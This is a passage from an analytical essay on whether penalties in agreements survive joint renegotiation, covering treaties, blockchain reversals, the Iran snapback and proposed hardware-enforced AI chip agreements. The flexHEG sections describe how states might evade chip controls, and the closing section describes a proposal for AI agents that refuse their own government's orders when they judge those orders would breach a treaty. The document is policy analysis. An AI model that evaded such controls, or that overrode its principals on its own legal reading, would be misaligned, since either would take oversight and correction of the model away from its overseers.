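Parties can generally get around both obstacles by leaving the old agreement as it is and signing another that undoes its effects. The race agreement is especially easy to undo in this way because its punishment consists of lifting the limits, which allows both rivals to race but does not compel them to. Even if nobody could alter the software, the rivals could keep to the old limits voluntarily or install a second system that imposes them again, and the punishment would then take effect exactly as written without hurting anybody.

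A waiting period has the same flaw if the rivals can trust each other to observe the limits while they wait. They may not have that trust, since one of them has just cheated and the machine no longer restrains the cheater. A one-period pact would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma with no machine to enforce the pact, unless the rivals could make later cooperation depend on keeping it.

Other punishments are harder to undo. If the machine destroys A's deposit, B could compensate A in a side agreement, but B has no reason to do so. The same applies if A pays a fine to B or if only A has to keep to the limits. Side agreements can undo the punishments that both parties want to avoid, which are the ones a ban on revision was supposed to protect.

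### Giving other people a say

The parties can also require a third party's consent for any revision. But if the third party can renegotiate too, all three might agree to drop a punishment that was no longer useful. In *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988), Mathias Dewatripont explains how private information can prevent this. A firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor may want to change the contract if the competitor enters the market anyway. The workers cannot tell how much the firm needs the change, so the two sides can fail to agree on a revision even when both could gain from one. The competitor can then take the original contract seriously.

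A third party with no private information can still make a waiver more expensive by charging for its signature. Tirole uses a similar argument about property. An inventor who needs one owner's permission to exploit an innovation might get half of its value, but only a third if he needs permission from two owners.

Applied to penalties, this gives a simple calculation. Take a shutdown that would cost each of the rivals 10, and suppose that some outsiders, who neither gain nor lose from it, must also sign any waiver. If everyone who has to sign gets an equal share of the 20 that the waiver saves, the violator's final loss is:

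| Signatures needed, including both rivals' | Violator's final loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 |

Requiring more parties to sign a revision therefore restores part of the deterrent that two rivals would have bargained away. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein found a comparable effect in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (1996). A company that could pay its debts might default anyway in the hope of renegotiating them. Borrowing from several creditors makes renegotiation harder, so the company has less to gain from defaulting on purpose.

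They also found a drawback to making renegotiation hard, which is that some companies default because they have no money, and then everybody would be better off if renegotiation were easy. The rivals face the same trade-off. In the table, the injured party loses as much as the violator, so with ten signatures it would lose 8 because of somebody else's breach. If the monitoring software made a mistake, both would lose 8 even though neither had done anything wrong.

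The parties can get around this obstacle by negotiating with fewer people. One creditor may buy the others' claims, or the agreement may let a majority bind the rest. If the eight outsiders in the last row appointed a single negotiator who took one share for all of them, the violator's loss would fall from 8 to 3.3. The rivals might also bypass the outsiders with a side agreement, as they might bypass a waiting period.

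What the outsiders want matters even more. The table assumes that they have no interest in the punishment and insist on being paid. But in a race agreement, the punishment is a renewed race, which most other countries would probably hate at least as much as the rivals do, so they would gladly sign a waiver for nothing. Adding them as signatories might cause some delay, but it would not add anyone who wanted the punishment carried out. This matters for proposals such as AI chips whose rules several states must approve.

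A third party guards against revision much better if it profits from the penalty, for example if the violator's deposit goes to a neutral state that must consent to any waiver. The Vienna Convention's protection for third states gives such an arrangement a legal basis. But a state that receives money whenever the software reports a breach has an interest in false reports.

### Contracts that run without a court

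The sceptics' first argument was that no court would enforce a ban on renegotiation. Smart contracts might avoid this problem because they don't need a court. The parties deposit money or other digital assets with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. These computers run the program and record the result. If the program contains no instruction for changing its terms, the parties can't change them by signing a new agreement.

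Economists have designed contracts that would solve many problems of renegotiation, but these contracts require the parties to commit to penalties. Courts dislike large penalties, and the parties can renegotiate the penalties too. Richard Holden and Anup Malani argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2021) that a smart contract could hold the penalty in advance and pay it out automatically, and that courts might tolerate this when sophisticated parties have deliberately chosen it.

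This answers the objection about courts well, but it does not deal with Hart's middleman. A smart contract controls only the assets that the parties have given it, and they can still make deals outside it. It also relies on someone to report outside events. If the program punishes A only when B reports a breach, A can pay B not to report it. The parties then waive the punishment without changing the code. Automatic monitoring prevents this, as long as neither party can influence what the monitor reports.

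Smart contracts may be useful even if somebody can replace them. Thomas Brzustowski, Alkis Georgiadis-Harris and Balázs Szentes examine this possibility in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (2023). The Coase conjecture concerns a seller of a durable good who cannot commit to future prices. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value the good at 100 or at 40, and only the buyer knows which. A seller who could commit to a price of 100 would earn 50 on average. If the seller cannot commit, the buyer expects the price to fall and waits, so a seller who can change the price very often earns only about 40.

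In their model, the seller can offer a contract that runs over many periods, and decides in each period whether to keep or replace it. They prove that the seller's profit stays above the low valuation by an amount that does not vanish, however patient the parties are. So even a contract that one party may discard at will can have some of the effects of a commitment. The result is about selling to a buyer with private information, so it probably does not apply directly to a breach that both rivals can see, but it is evidence against the assumption that a right to revise makes a contract worthless.

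### When blockchains changed their minds about a payment

The Ethereum blockchain provided an early test of whether code is beyond anyone's power to revise. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund made up of smart contracts. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks.

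Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the software, which moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll of ether holders, about 87 per cent of the votes, weighted by holdings, were in favour, though these votes represented only a small fraction of all ether. On 20 July, most of the miners, who ran the network's computers, switched to the new version. A minority refused, and their unaltered ledger, on which the attacker kept the money, survives as Ethereum Classic.

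A more recent intervention was faster. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators, who process Sui's transactions, froze about $162 million of it by refusing to process any from the attacker's accounts. In a vote a week later, validators with about 91 per cent of the voting power supported changing the software so that the money could be returned without the attacker's signature. The attacker had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no power over it.

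Both cases show that people can override code if enough of those who run it agree. But the interventions rescued the victims at the attacker's expense, and nobody asked the attacker to consent, so the cases do not show that deterrence failed because the parties forgave a breach. If anything, a potential thief should now expect to keep less. In a waiver, by contrast, the violator and the victim would both ask the operators to cancel a penalty.

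Two ordinary companies would probably struggle to get such a request approved. Thousands of strangers would have to change the software they all use to settle a private matter between two other parties, and some would object on principle. The operators are in effect a third party whose consent is hard to get. The DAO succeeded partly because it held such a large share of all ether that its investors' losses affected everyone who used the currency. A race agreement between two great powers would be at least as prominent. If those powers also ran the computers that enforced it, or could put pressure on the people who did, they would not need to persuade many strangers.

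## What have treaties with waivable penalties shown?

When a treaty has many members, punishing a breach can hurt states that complied. Suppose one country exceeds its emissions target and the others respond by abandoning theirs. All then suffer from the extra warming, and each additional country that joins the punishment adds to the harm. A large group may therefore have even more reason to forgive a breach than two rivals do.

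Barrett applied renegotiation-proofness to environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He examined the effect of the number of countries in more detail in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), a draft of the article published as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999).

### Why large treaties struggle to punish

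In Barrett's model, *N* identical states decide in every period whether to cooperate, for example by cutting emissions. If *z* of them cooperate, a state that defects gets *bz* and a state that cooperates gets *dz* − *c*. Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, and *b* and *d* are the benefits that each cooperating state brings to a defector and to a cooperator, respectively. Barrett chooses these numbers so that the states face a prisoner's dilemma.

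He considers a version of penance for many parties. After a breach, the violator cooperates alone for one period while all the others defect, and then they all go back to cooperating. Each punisher gets *b* in the punishment period, because only one state is cooperating. If the punishers overlooked the breach, each would get *dN* − *c*. They therefore want to carry out the punishment only if *b* ≥ *dN* − *c*, or

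*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

States get nothing when nobody cooperates, so *dN* − *c* is also each state's gain from the treaty as a whole. Full cooperation therefore survives only if that gain is no more than the benefit a defector gets from one other state's cooperation. A more valuable treaty is harder to enforce because the punishers have to give up that value for as long as the punishment lasts.

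At most two states can sustain full cooperation when *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4. As many as 150 can when *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, but each then gives up 149 to gain 150, so it is only 1 better off. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can cooperate fully only when cooperation achieves little.

Barrett uses "little" to mean little compared with what states would do anyway. He puts the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, in this category. The benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had joined. The harder task was to attract poorer countries and keep production from moving to states outside the treaty. The protocol did this partly by restricting trade with non-members.

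Barrett also asks what would happen if states always complied with the treaties they signed. They could still refuse to sign, and the number of signatories in equilibrium is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. With *b* = *d* = 3, *c* = 4 and five states, two sign and cooperate while the other three benefit without cooperating. The worst a signatory can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat that stops states from leaving also stops them from cheating. Barrett therefore considers participation the harder problem.

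In *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, Helland and Hovi (2004) tested two of the model's predictions in a laboratory, under conditions that closely matched its assumptions. The model predicts that cooperation increases when contributing becomes more expensive, and that the number of cooperators doesn't depend on the size of the group. The experiment gave very little support to either prediction, so the formula should not be read as a forecast of how many states will cooperate.

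### Letting only some states punish

The punishers hurt themselves in Barrett's model because they all defect at once. Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, divide the world into two regions, each with its own treaty, and find that the two treaties together can sustain more cooperating states than a single global one. As Fujita and Takashima (2016) explain in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, only states in the violator's own region punish it. Those states still benefit from the other region's emissions cuts. Froyn and Hovi (2008) limited the number of punishers within a single treaty, which allowed every country to take part.

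An example with five states shows how this works. Each state that cooperates gives 2 to every state, itself included, at a cost of 5 to itself. If all five cooperate, each gets 10 − 5 = 5. Barrett's limit is (2 + 5)/2, or 3.5, so he would expect no more than three states to sustain full cooperation. The table gives the payoffs in the punishment period for different numbers of punishers, with every other innocent state continuing to cooperate:

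| Punishers | Each punisher gets | Violator gets if it cooperates | Violator gets if it defects again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The punishers must get at least the 5 they would get from full cooperation, which rules out having three or four punishers. The violator must get less than 5 even if it resists, which rules out having just one, so the number of punishers must be two.

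With two punishers, a state that breaches gains 3 at first (it gets 8 instead of 5) and loses 4 in the next period (it gets 1 instead of 5). The punishment deters a breach if 4δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/4. The violator would also gain 3 by refusing to cooperate during its punishment. If refusing restarts the punishment, the same threshold is enough to make it submit.

The two bystanders cooperate throughout, yet they get 1 each, the same as the violator. Each would gain 3 by defecting too, so the treaty must include the same punishment for them if they do, and again δ must be at least 3/4.

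Barrett had considered limiting the number of punishers but rejected the idea because the bystanders would always prefer to forgive. He acknowledged that requiring every innocent state to favour the punishment might be too strict, so he also considered letting the innocent states pay each other, but this did not raise his limit. In the example, the four innocent states get 14 between them during the punishment and would get 20 if they waived it. The bystanders could therefore compensate the punishers for the 2 they would lose by waiving it and still be 6 better off.

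Froyn and Hovi reach a more hopeful conclusion because they use the weaker test, under which a punishment fails only if everybody would gain by abandoning it. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) extends the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions. It proves that sufficiently patient countries can always sustain an efficient treaty under this test, so they need not choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many. Whether one accepts this conclusion depends largely on who has to agree to waive a punishment.

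### How the voting rule decides

In the five-state example, a waiver is worth 4 to the violator and 4 to each bystander, and it costs each punisher 1. Three states therefore favour it and two oppose it. If they vote according to these interests and cannot pay each other, the result depends entirely on the rule:

| Voting rule | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A waiver needs all five states | 3 | Punishment |
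| A waiver needs four of the five | 3 | Punishment |
| A waiver needs three of the five | 3 | Waiver |
| A waiver needs three of the four states other than the violator | 2 | Punishment |
| Punishment needs four of the five | 2 | No punishment |

Under the simple majority rule, a state considering a breach expects a payoff of 8 now and 5 in every later period, so it isn't deterred, however patient it is. Excluding the violator from the vote solves the problem here, but it might not if two states were in breach at once and could vote to waive each other's penalties.

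The second and last rules both require four votes. Neither side has four, so the rules produce opposite results because they differ on what happens when a vote fails. This default matters only if the threshold is above a simple majority. With a threshold of three, the violator and the bystanders would win under either default.

Payments weaken even the unanimity rule, as they weaken penance between two rivals. The violator could buy the punishers' consent for about 2 in total, less than the 3 it gained from the breach, and the bystanders would also have reason to contribute.

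### Moving the burden instead of reducing it

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, found a way to punish without bystanders. In their scheme, which they call Linear Compensation, a country that cuts its emissions too little has to cut more in the next period, and the others may cut less by the same total. The rule is

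new obligation = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

Suppose five countries each have a target of 10 units, the factor is 1.25, and country A falls short by 5. The average shortfall is 1, so A must contribute 10 + 4 × 1.25 = 15 units in the next period. The others must contribute 8.75 each, which keeps the total at 50. If everyone complies, all five return to 10 the period after.

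The four innocent countries benefit from this punishment because they get the same climate for less effort, so only A would vote to waive it. A also couldn't gain by paying the others for a waiver, because the scheme keeps the total at its best level and only redistributes the cost, much as a fine does when the violator pays it to the other party. For countries that benefit equally, a factor of at least 1/δ is enough to deter a breach by one country or by a group acting together.

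The scheme also handles mistakes well, because a small shortfall leads to a small correction that lasts one period. But it makes demanding assumptions. The countries must know the best total, and they must be able to trade emission permits in an efficient market, so that an extra cut costs the same everywhere. If A keeps refusing, the others keep reducing their efforts until the damage to the climate outweighs what A is saving. Heitzig and colleagues concede that this may not work if there is a limit to how much the countries can emit or how much damage they can suffer. The scheme suits only agreements about a quantity that countries can divide and reassign.

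### The European Union's deficit rules

Euro-area governments promise to keep annual budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP. If one exceeds the limit, the Council, made up of member states' ministers, can set it a deadline, then order it to act and eventually fine it. The Council found excessive deficits in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June, and told both to correct them by 2004. When it became clear that neither would, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed moving both a step closer to fines.

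On 25 November 2003, the Commission's proposals did not get enough votes. The euro area's ministers instead suspended both procedures in return for promises from France and Germany to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against the suspension.

The suspensions of the French and German cases each passed with exactly the two-thirds of weighted votes that the treaty required. The treaty barred each state from voting on its own case but not on the other's. Under the weights then in force, each suspension received 40 of 60 votes, including Germany's 10 in France's case and France's 10 in Germany's. If the treaty had excluded both states from both votes, each suspension would have received 30 of 50 votes and failed.

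The Commission challenged the suspension in the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled it in July 2004 because the Council had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, as the treaty required. But the Court also accepted that a procedure can stall because the Council lacks a majority for the next step, so the ruling did not revive the threat of fines. The Council closed both cases in 2007, and neither country paid anything.

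The suspension looks like a joint waiver, but the idea that punishment would have hurt all the parties explains it poorly. Under the rules at the time, fines would have gone to the euro-area states that did not have excessive deficits, so most of the states that voted for the suspension stood to gain from a fine, if only a little. However, the November vote was still some way short of a fine, and forcing large, weak economies to cut spending might have hurt their neighbours.

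Power and the hope of similar treatment seem to me better explanations, though we can't infer a government's motives from its vote. Germany and France were the largest economies in the euro area, and each needed the other's support. Portugal, which also voted for the suspension, was under the same procedure. A state that expects to break a rule one day has a reason to forgive others who break it, and the two-party models leave this reason out.

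In 2011, after the debt crisis, the EU reversed the default for fines. Under Regulation 1173/2011, the Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of GDP, which is adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. The Commission can also recommend a smaller fine, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the state concerned.

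Spain and Portugal tested the new rule in 2016. On 12 July, the Council found that neither had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. Spain's normal fine would have been about €2 billion, but both countries asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The Council adopted that recommendation in August and gave both countries more time to reduce their deficits.

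The reversed vote makes any Commission recommendation hard to overturn, including one to impose no fine. In effect, the reform moved the power to waive fines from the ministers to the Commission. The money from a fine would have gone to the euro area's rescue fund, so the Commission had little to gain from imposing one and would have taken much of the political blame. Spain had only a caretaker government at the time, and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. The political harm a fine could have done therefore probably explains this waiver better than any bargain among the members.

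EU institutions do impose fines on governments when less is at stake. In July 2015, the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because authorities in the Valencia region had misreported deficit data. That fine was less than a hundredth of the one the Council cancelled a year later.

### Kyoto's surcharge

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries for the years 2008 to 2012. Its members adopted compliance rules in 2005. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next commitment period, so an excess of 100 million tonnes would reduce its next allowance by 130 million. It would also lose the right to sell allowances and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

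A 30 per cent surcharge over five years is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 per cent a year. If a country were certain to have to repay the debt, it would lose by running it up if its discount factor for a whole commitment period was above about 0.77, so by this measure the penalty was reasonably strong.

But the countries still had to negotiate their limits for the next period. A country with a debt of 130 million tonnes could ask for a limit 130 million tonnes higher, and the others might agree rather than have it leave the treaty. That would waive the penalty without changing the rule. If a country refused to accept any new limit, there would be nothing to deduct the debt from.

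Heitzig and colleagues find two other faults. The violator has to cut more in the next period while nobody else cuts less, so total cuts exceed the efficient amount and all the countries have a reason to renegotiate. A country that never meets its obligations can also carry its debt forward forever. Heitzig and colleagues suggest keeping the penalty but reducing the other countries' obligations to match.

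The members had not made the penalty legally binding either. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for that, but they adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were well above that level. On 12 December 2011, its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, and put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the commitment period. Canada did not need the other parties to waive a penalty, because the protocol allowed any member to leave with a year's notice.

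Exit therefore explains the Canadian case better than a joint waiver does. Soon after the Kyoto conference, Barrett had noted that the protocol, unlike the Montreal Protocol, had no means of deterring free-riders. The United States never ratified it, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia did not accept limits for the second period. That period was due to run from 2013 to 2020, but the amendment creating it came into force only on the period's last day, 31 December 2020.

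The countries that remained bound by their Kyoto Protocol limits through the end of 2012 met them, some by buying allowances from others. This is only limited evidence that the penalty worked. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually comply with treaties because they avoid promising much. Russia, for example, could meet its limit easily because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry in the 1990s.

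A future treaty could punish countries for staying out, but they would have to agree to that too. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* considers such an agreement less likely but suggests that, if feasible, it might get all the main emitters to cooperate.

### Iran and the vote to keep sanctions away

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted most of its sanctions in return. The negotiators foresaw that Russia or China might veto any later attempt to punish Iran. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, therefore set an unusual default, under which an attempt to reimpose sanctions would succeed unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

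Under the procedure, known as snapback, a participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of a serious breach. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions off. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return. The resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so the United States, Britain and France could each ensure the sanctions' return with a veto.

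France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the parties did not reach a deal. The Security Council then voted twice:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions off | 4 | 9 | 2 |
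| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal's arrangements by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour both times. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York.

Each proposal received only four votes in favour, so both would have failed even if nobody had a veto. The default still mattered a great deal, because under the Council's ordinary procedure somebody would have had to propose new sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them. As in the five-state example, neither side could pass a resolution of its own, so the result depended on what happened if none passed.

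The European governments also had little reason to waive the punishment. American sanctions had already driven most European companies out of Iran, so Europe lost little by restoring the UN sanctions. The Europeans did offer a delay, which amounted to a temporary waiver, but Iran did not meet their conditions. This case supports the view that a penalty can remain credible even when the parties can jointly revise it, if the party whose consent is needed loses little by carrying it out.

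The Iran nuclear deal is much weaker evidence that snapback deters breaches. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the 3.67 per cent allowed. But the United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. That took away much of what Iran gained by complying, so Iran had less to lose from snapback.

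Snapback was automatic only once someone gave notice. France, Germany and Britain began the Iran deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but held back from snapback for more than five years while they tried to negotiate. They used it less than two months before their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Until then, they had in effect waived the punishment by doing nothing, which required no vote and no signature from Iran.

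The parties also disagreed about who could give notice. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected, largely because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and the Council took no action. When the European governments succeeded in 2025, Iran, Russia and China rejected their notice as invalid too. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning under the UN's procedure, but the UN still depended on them to enforce those sanctions at home.

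## Who could change the rules in proposed machine-enforced AI agreements?

As of late 2026, no states have concluded a race agreement, whether machine-enforced or not. The closest step so far came after the September 2026 summit between the United States and China, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither government's statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions a limit on development. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a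 system of incident warnings but did not expect comprehensive rules.

In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It includes no foreign rivals.

Machine-enforced AI agreements exist only as designs, and none has been tested in a real dispute. But some of the designs specify in detail who could change the rules.

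### Rules on the chip

The most detailed design is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can record and block what the chip does. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

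States could use these processors in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, the processors only produce trustworthy evidence, such as proof that a state has trained no model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The other states have to retaliate if the evidence is missing or bad. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors enforce the limits themselves. For example, they might halt a large training run unless the model passes certain safety tests.

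A ruleset makes a breach harder to commit, whereas the software in the rivals' example only responds to one. To breach the agreement, a state would have to defeat the devices or secretly build a stock of chips without them. The parties would still need some response to a state that did either, and they might prefer not to carry it out.

The parties change the ruleset by signing an update. Each state entitled to approve updates, called an approver, holds a secret key that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. The manufacturer stores the matching public keys in every guarantee processor, which installs an update only if it carries enough valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that different kinds of updates could need different approvers, and that an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones.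 The approvers could then jointly change the rules for making revisions, much as the parties to a treaty can.

A single state could not free its own chips this way. It could slowly leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors, but the other states would have time to react.

### When the approvers disagree

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a simple arrangement in which all approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version locks. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

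They also consider several alternatives, which lead to very different results when the talks fail:

| Update rule | If the approvers disagree |
|---|---|
| All approvers must sign a change | The current rules stay until they expire |
| A supermajority can change the rules | The change also binds the states that opposed it |
| Rules expire, and nobody can extend them | All the chips lock |
| Rules expire, but one approver can extend them | The current rules continue if any approver wants them to |
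| Rules expire, but a majority can extend them | The current rules continue only if a majority wants them to |
| Expired chips fall back on a baseline ruleset | Small or pre-approved computations continue, and other work stops |
| Rules can only become looser (a ratchet) | The current rules stay, and no later agreement can tighten them |

Requiring every signature protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide whether the rules get stricter. A supermajority rule avoids this. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes, so with ten votes and a threshold of seven it needs four. If a state has fewer, the others could agree to slow down the type of chip it relies on over its objection. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto.

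The expiry date gives each approver a second veto, over whether the chips run at all. Without an expiry date, owners might never install stricter rules or security fixes. But if nobody can extend the old version, any approver can threaten to shut down the whole system by withholding its signature. The threat is especially useful to a state that has secretly removed the controls from its own chips, because a shutdown would hurt only the others.

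Letting a single approver extend the rules removes that threat but creates another problem. Suppose all approvers sign a stricter version, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Chips could prove which version they are running, but the approver might claim that those chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor too, which would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

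The proposed compromise, extension by a majority, doesn't help in an agreement between two rivals. A majority would require both signatures, so either rival could lock all the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, either can keep the old rules in force indefinitely. The rivals have to choose between requiring one signature and requiring two, or give a third party a signing key.

A baseline ruleset would make the first default less drastic by letting chips with expired rules still run small clusters, or particular models that the authorities had irrevocably declared safe, but not general frontier research. Aarne and Petrie see a possible advantage in letting any approver veto that research, since its dangers would affect everyone. The baseline would have to be right from the start, because nobody could force owners to install corrections. They consider such a baseline too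 difficult for early versions of the technology.

In the rivals' example, the punishment is to lift the limits on certain chips. A ratchet would allow this because it loosens the rules, but would prevent the rivals from tightening them again. The rivals could waive the punishment before it took effect, but afterwards they could not restore the limits on those chips, even if both signed. They would have to restrain themselves voluntarily or install new hardware.

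### Licences and fixed commitments

All these rules apply to everyone's chips at once, so a general lockdown hurts the injured party along with the violator. FlexHEGs could also support penalties for one party only. Petrie and colleagues describe an operating licence, a signed permission that a particular chip needs to run or to do certain kinds of work. The licence expires after a set time, and the issuers can switch the chip off by not renewing the licence. They cannot rely on sending a "stop" signal, because the chip's owner could block it.

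How a waiver would work depends on which governments must sign a chip's licence. If every government in a group must sign, one injured government can disable a violator's chips by not signing, so a waiver needs its active consent. If one government's licence is enough, the chips stop working only when all of them refuse, so a violator that belongs to the group could license its own chips.

States could also temporarily give up their freedom to revise. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, the owner of a set of chips irrevocably commits them to a ruleset for a fixed period. Another state can make the same commitment in return, and both can promise to renew well before the period ends, so that a refusal to renew gives the other side some warning. Like the waiting period between rivals, this period must be impossible to shorten after a breach.

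The most worrying case for these designs is a violator that blocks changes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a flaw that frees a very large number of its chips, then refuses to sign any update. The other states' chips would stay under the old limits because releasing them requires the violator's signature, so the joint revision right would protect the violator from retaliation. The parties could avoid this by programming the chips in advance to be released after a confirmed breach without a new signature, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as confirmation.

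### A model that assumes retaliation

Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two powers would keep to such an agreement. Each gets 1 if both comply. If either defects, the other responds by abandoning the limits, and the race ends in one of three ways: one side wins, the other side wins, or a catastrophe harms both. Winning is worth *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *d*, and the first to defect wins with probability *p* when there is no catastrophe, the expected payoffs are

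first defector: *W*(1 − *d*)*p*

other side: *W*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*).

Neither side gains by defecting first as long as *W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1. Aarne and Petrie take *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as reasonable values, and the agreement is then stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They point out that the result is sensitive to how much a state values victory, which the same formula shows for other values:

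| Value of winning (*W*) | Highest stable *p* if *d* = 0.1 | Highest stable *p* if *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% |

Between equal rivals, the first defector presumably has at least an even chance, so an agreement in the last row would fail.

If the risk is high enough, the agreement is stable even when the first defector is certain to win. Setting *p* = 1 gives the condition *d* > 1 − 1/*W*. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality. The two agree at *W* = 2, but for larger values of *W* the printed threshold is too low. At *W* = 4 and *d* = 0.3, for example, it implies that nobody would defect, although a certain winner would get 2.8 by defecting.

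Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare the two kinds of agreement. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, which keeps *p* close to one half. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions may build a long lead while its rival is still trying to free its own chips. They conclude that verification would probably be more stable if it addressed the risks adequately. But it would leave both sides with unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed.

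In the model, the other side always abandons the agreement after detecting a breach and cannot waive retaliation. Given the payoffs, however, it might prefer to waive it. With *W* = 1.5, *d* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6, a race is worth 0.81 to the first defector and 0.54 to the other side, but restoring the agreement would be worth about 1 to each. Permanent defection has the same problem. If the defector could also keep a small lead worth, say, 0.05, a breach that was certain to be waived would be worth 1.05 to it, more than it gets by complying.

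Aarne and Petrie discuss recovery from small violations, but outside the model. A defector could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. This would resemble penance if the inspections left the defector worse off and the other side better off. The model's payoffs don't include these inspections, so we can't use the model to work out how much inspection would deter a breach.

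### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

FlexHEGs control the chips, but states could also try to control which instructions their AI systems follow. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey the government that deploys them but refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. For example, such an agent would refuse an official's order to begin a secret training run that the treaty prohibits.

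The article describes one way this could work with current methods. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent looks for treaty provisions that might apply and works out their plausible meanings. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body designated by the treaty. It then estimates the probability that the action would be a breach, and refuses if that probability exceeds the level of legal risk the parties have accepted. The agent does this because its developers trained it to, and does not need to expect a penalty for itself or its government.

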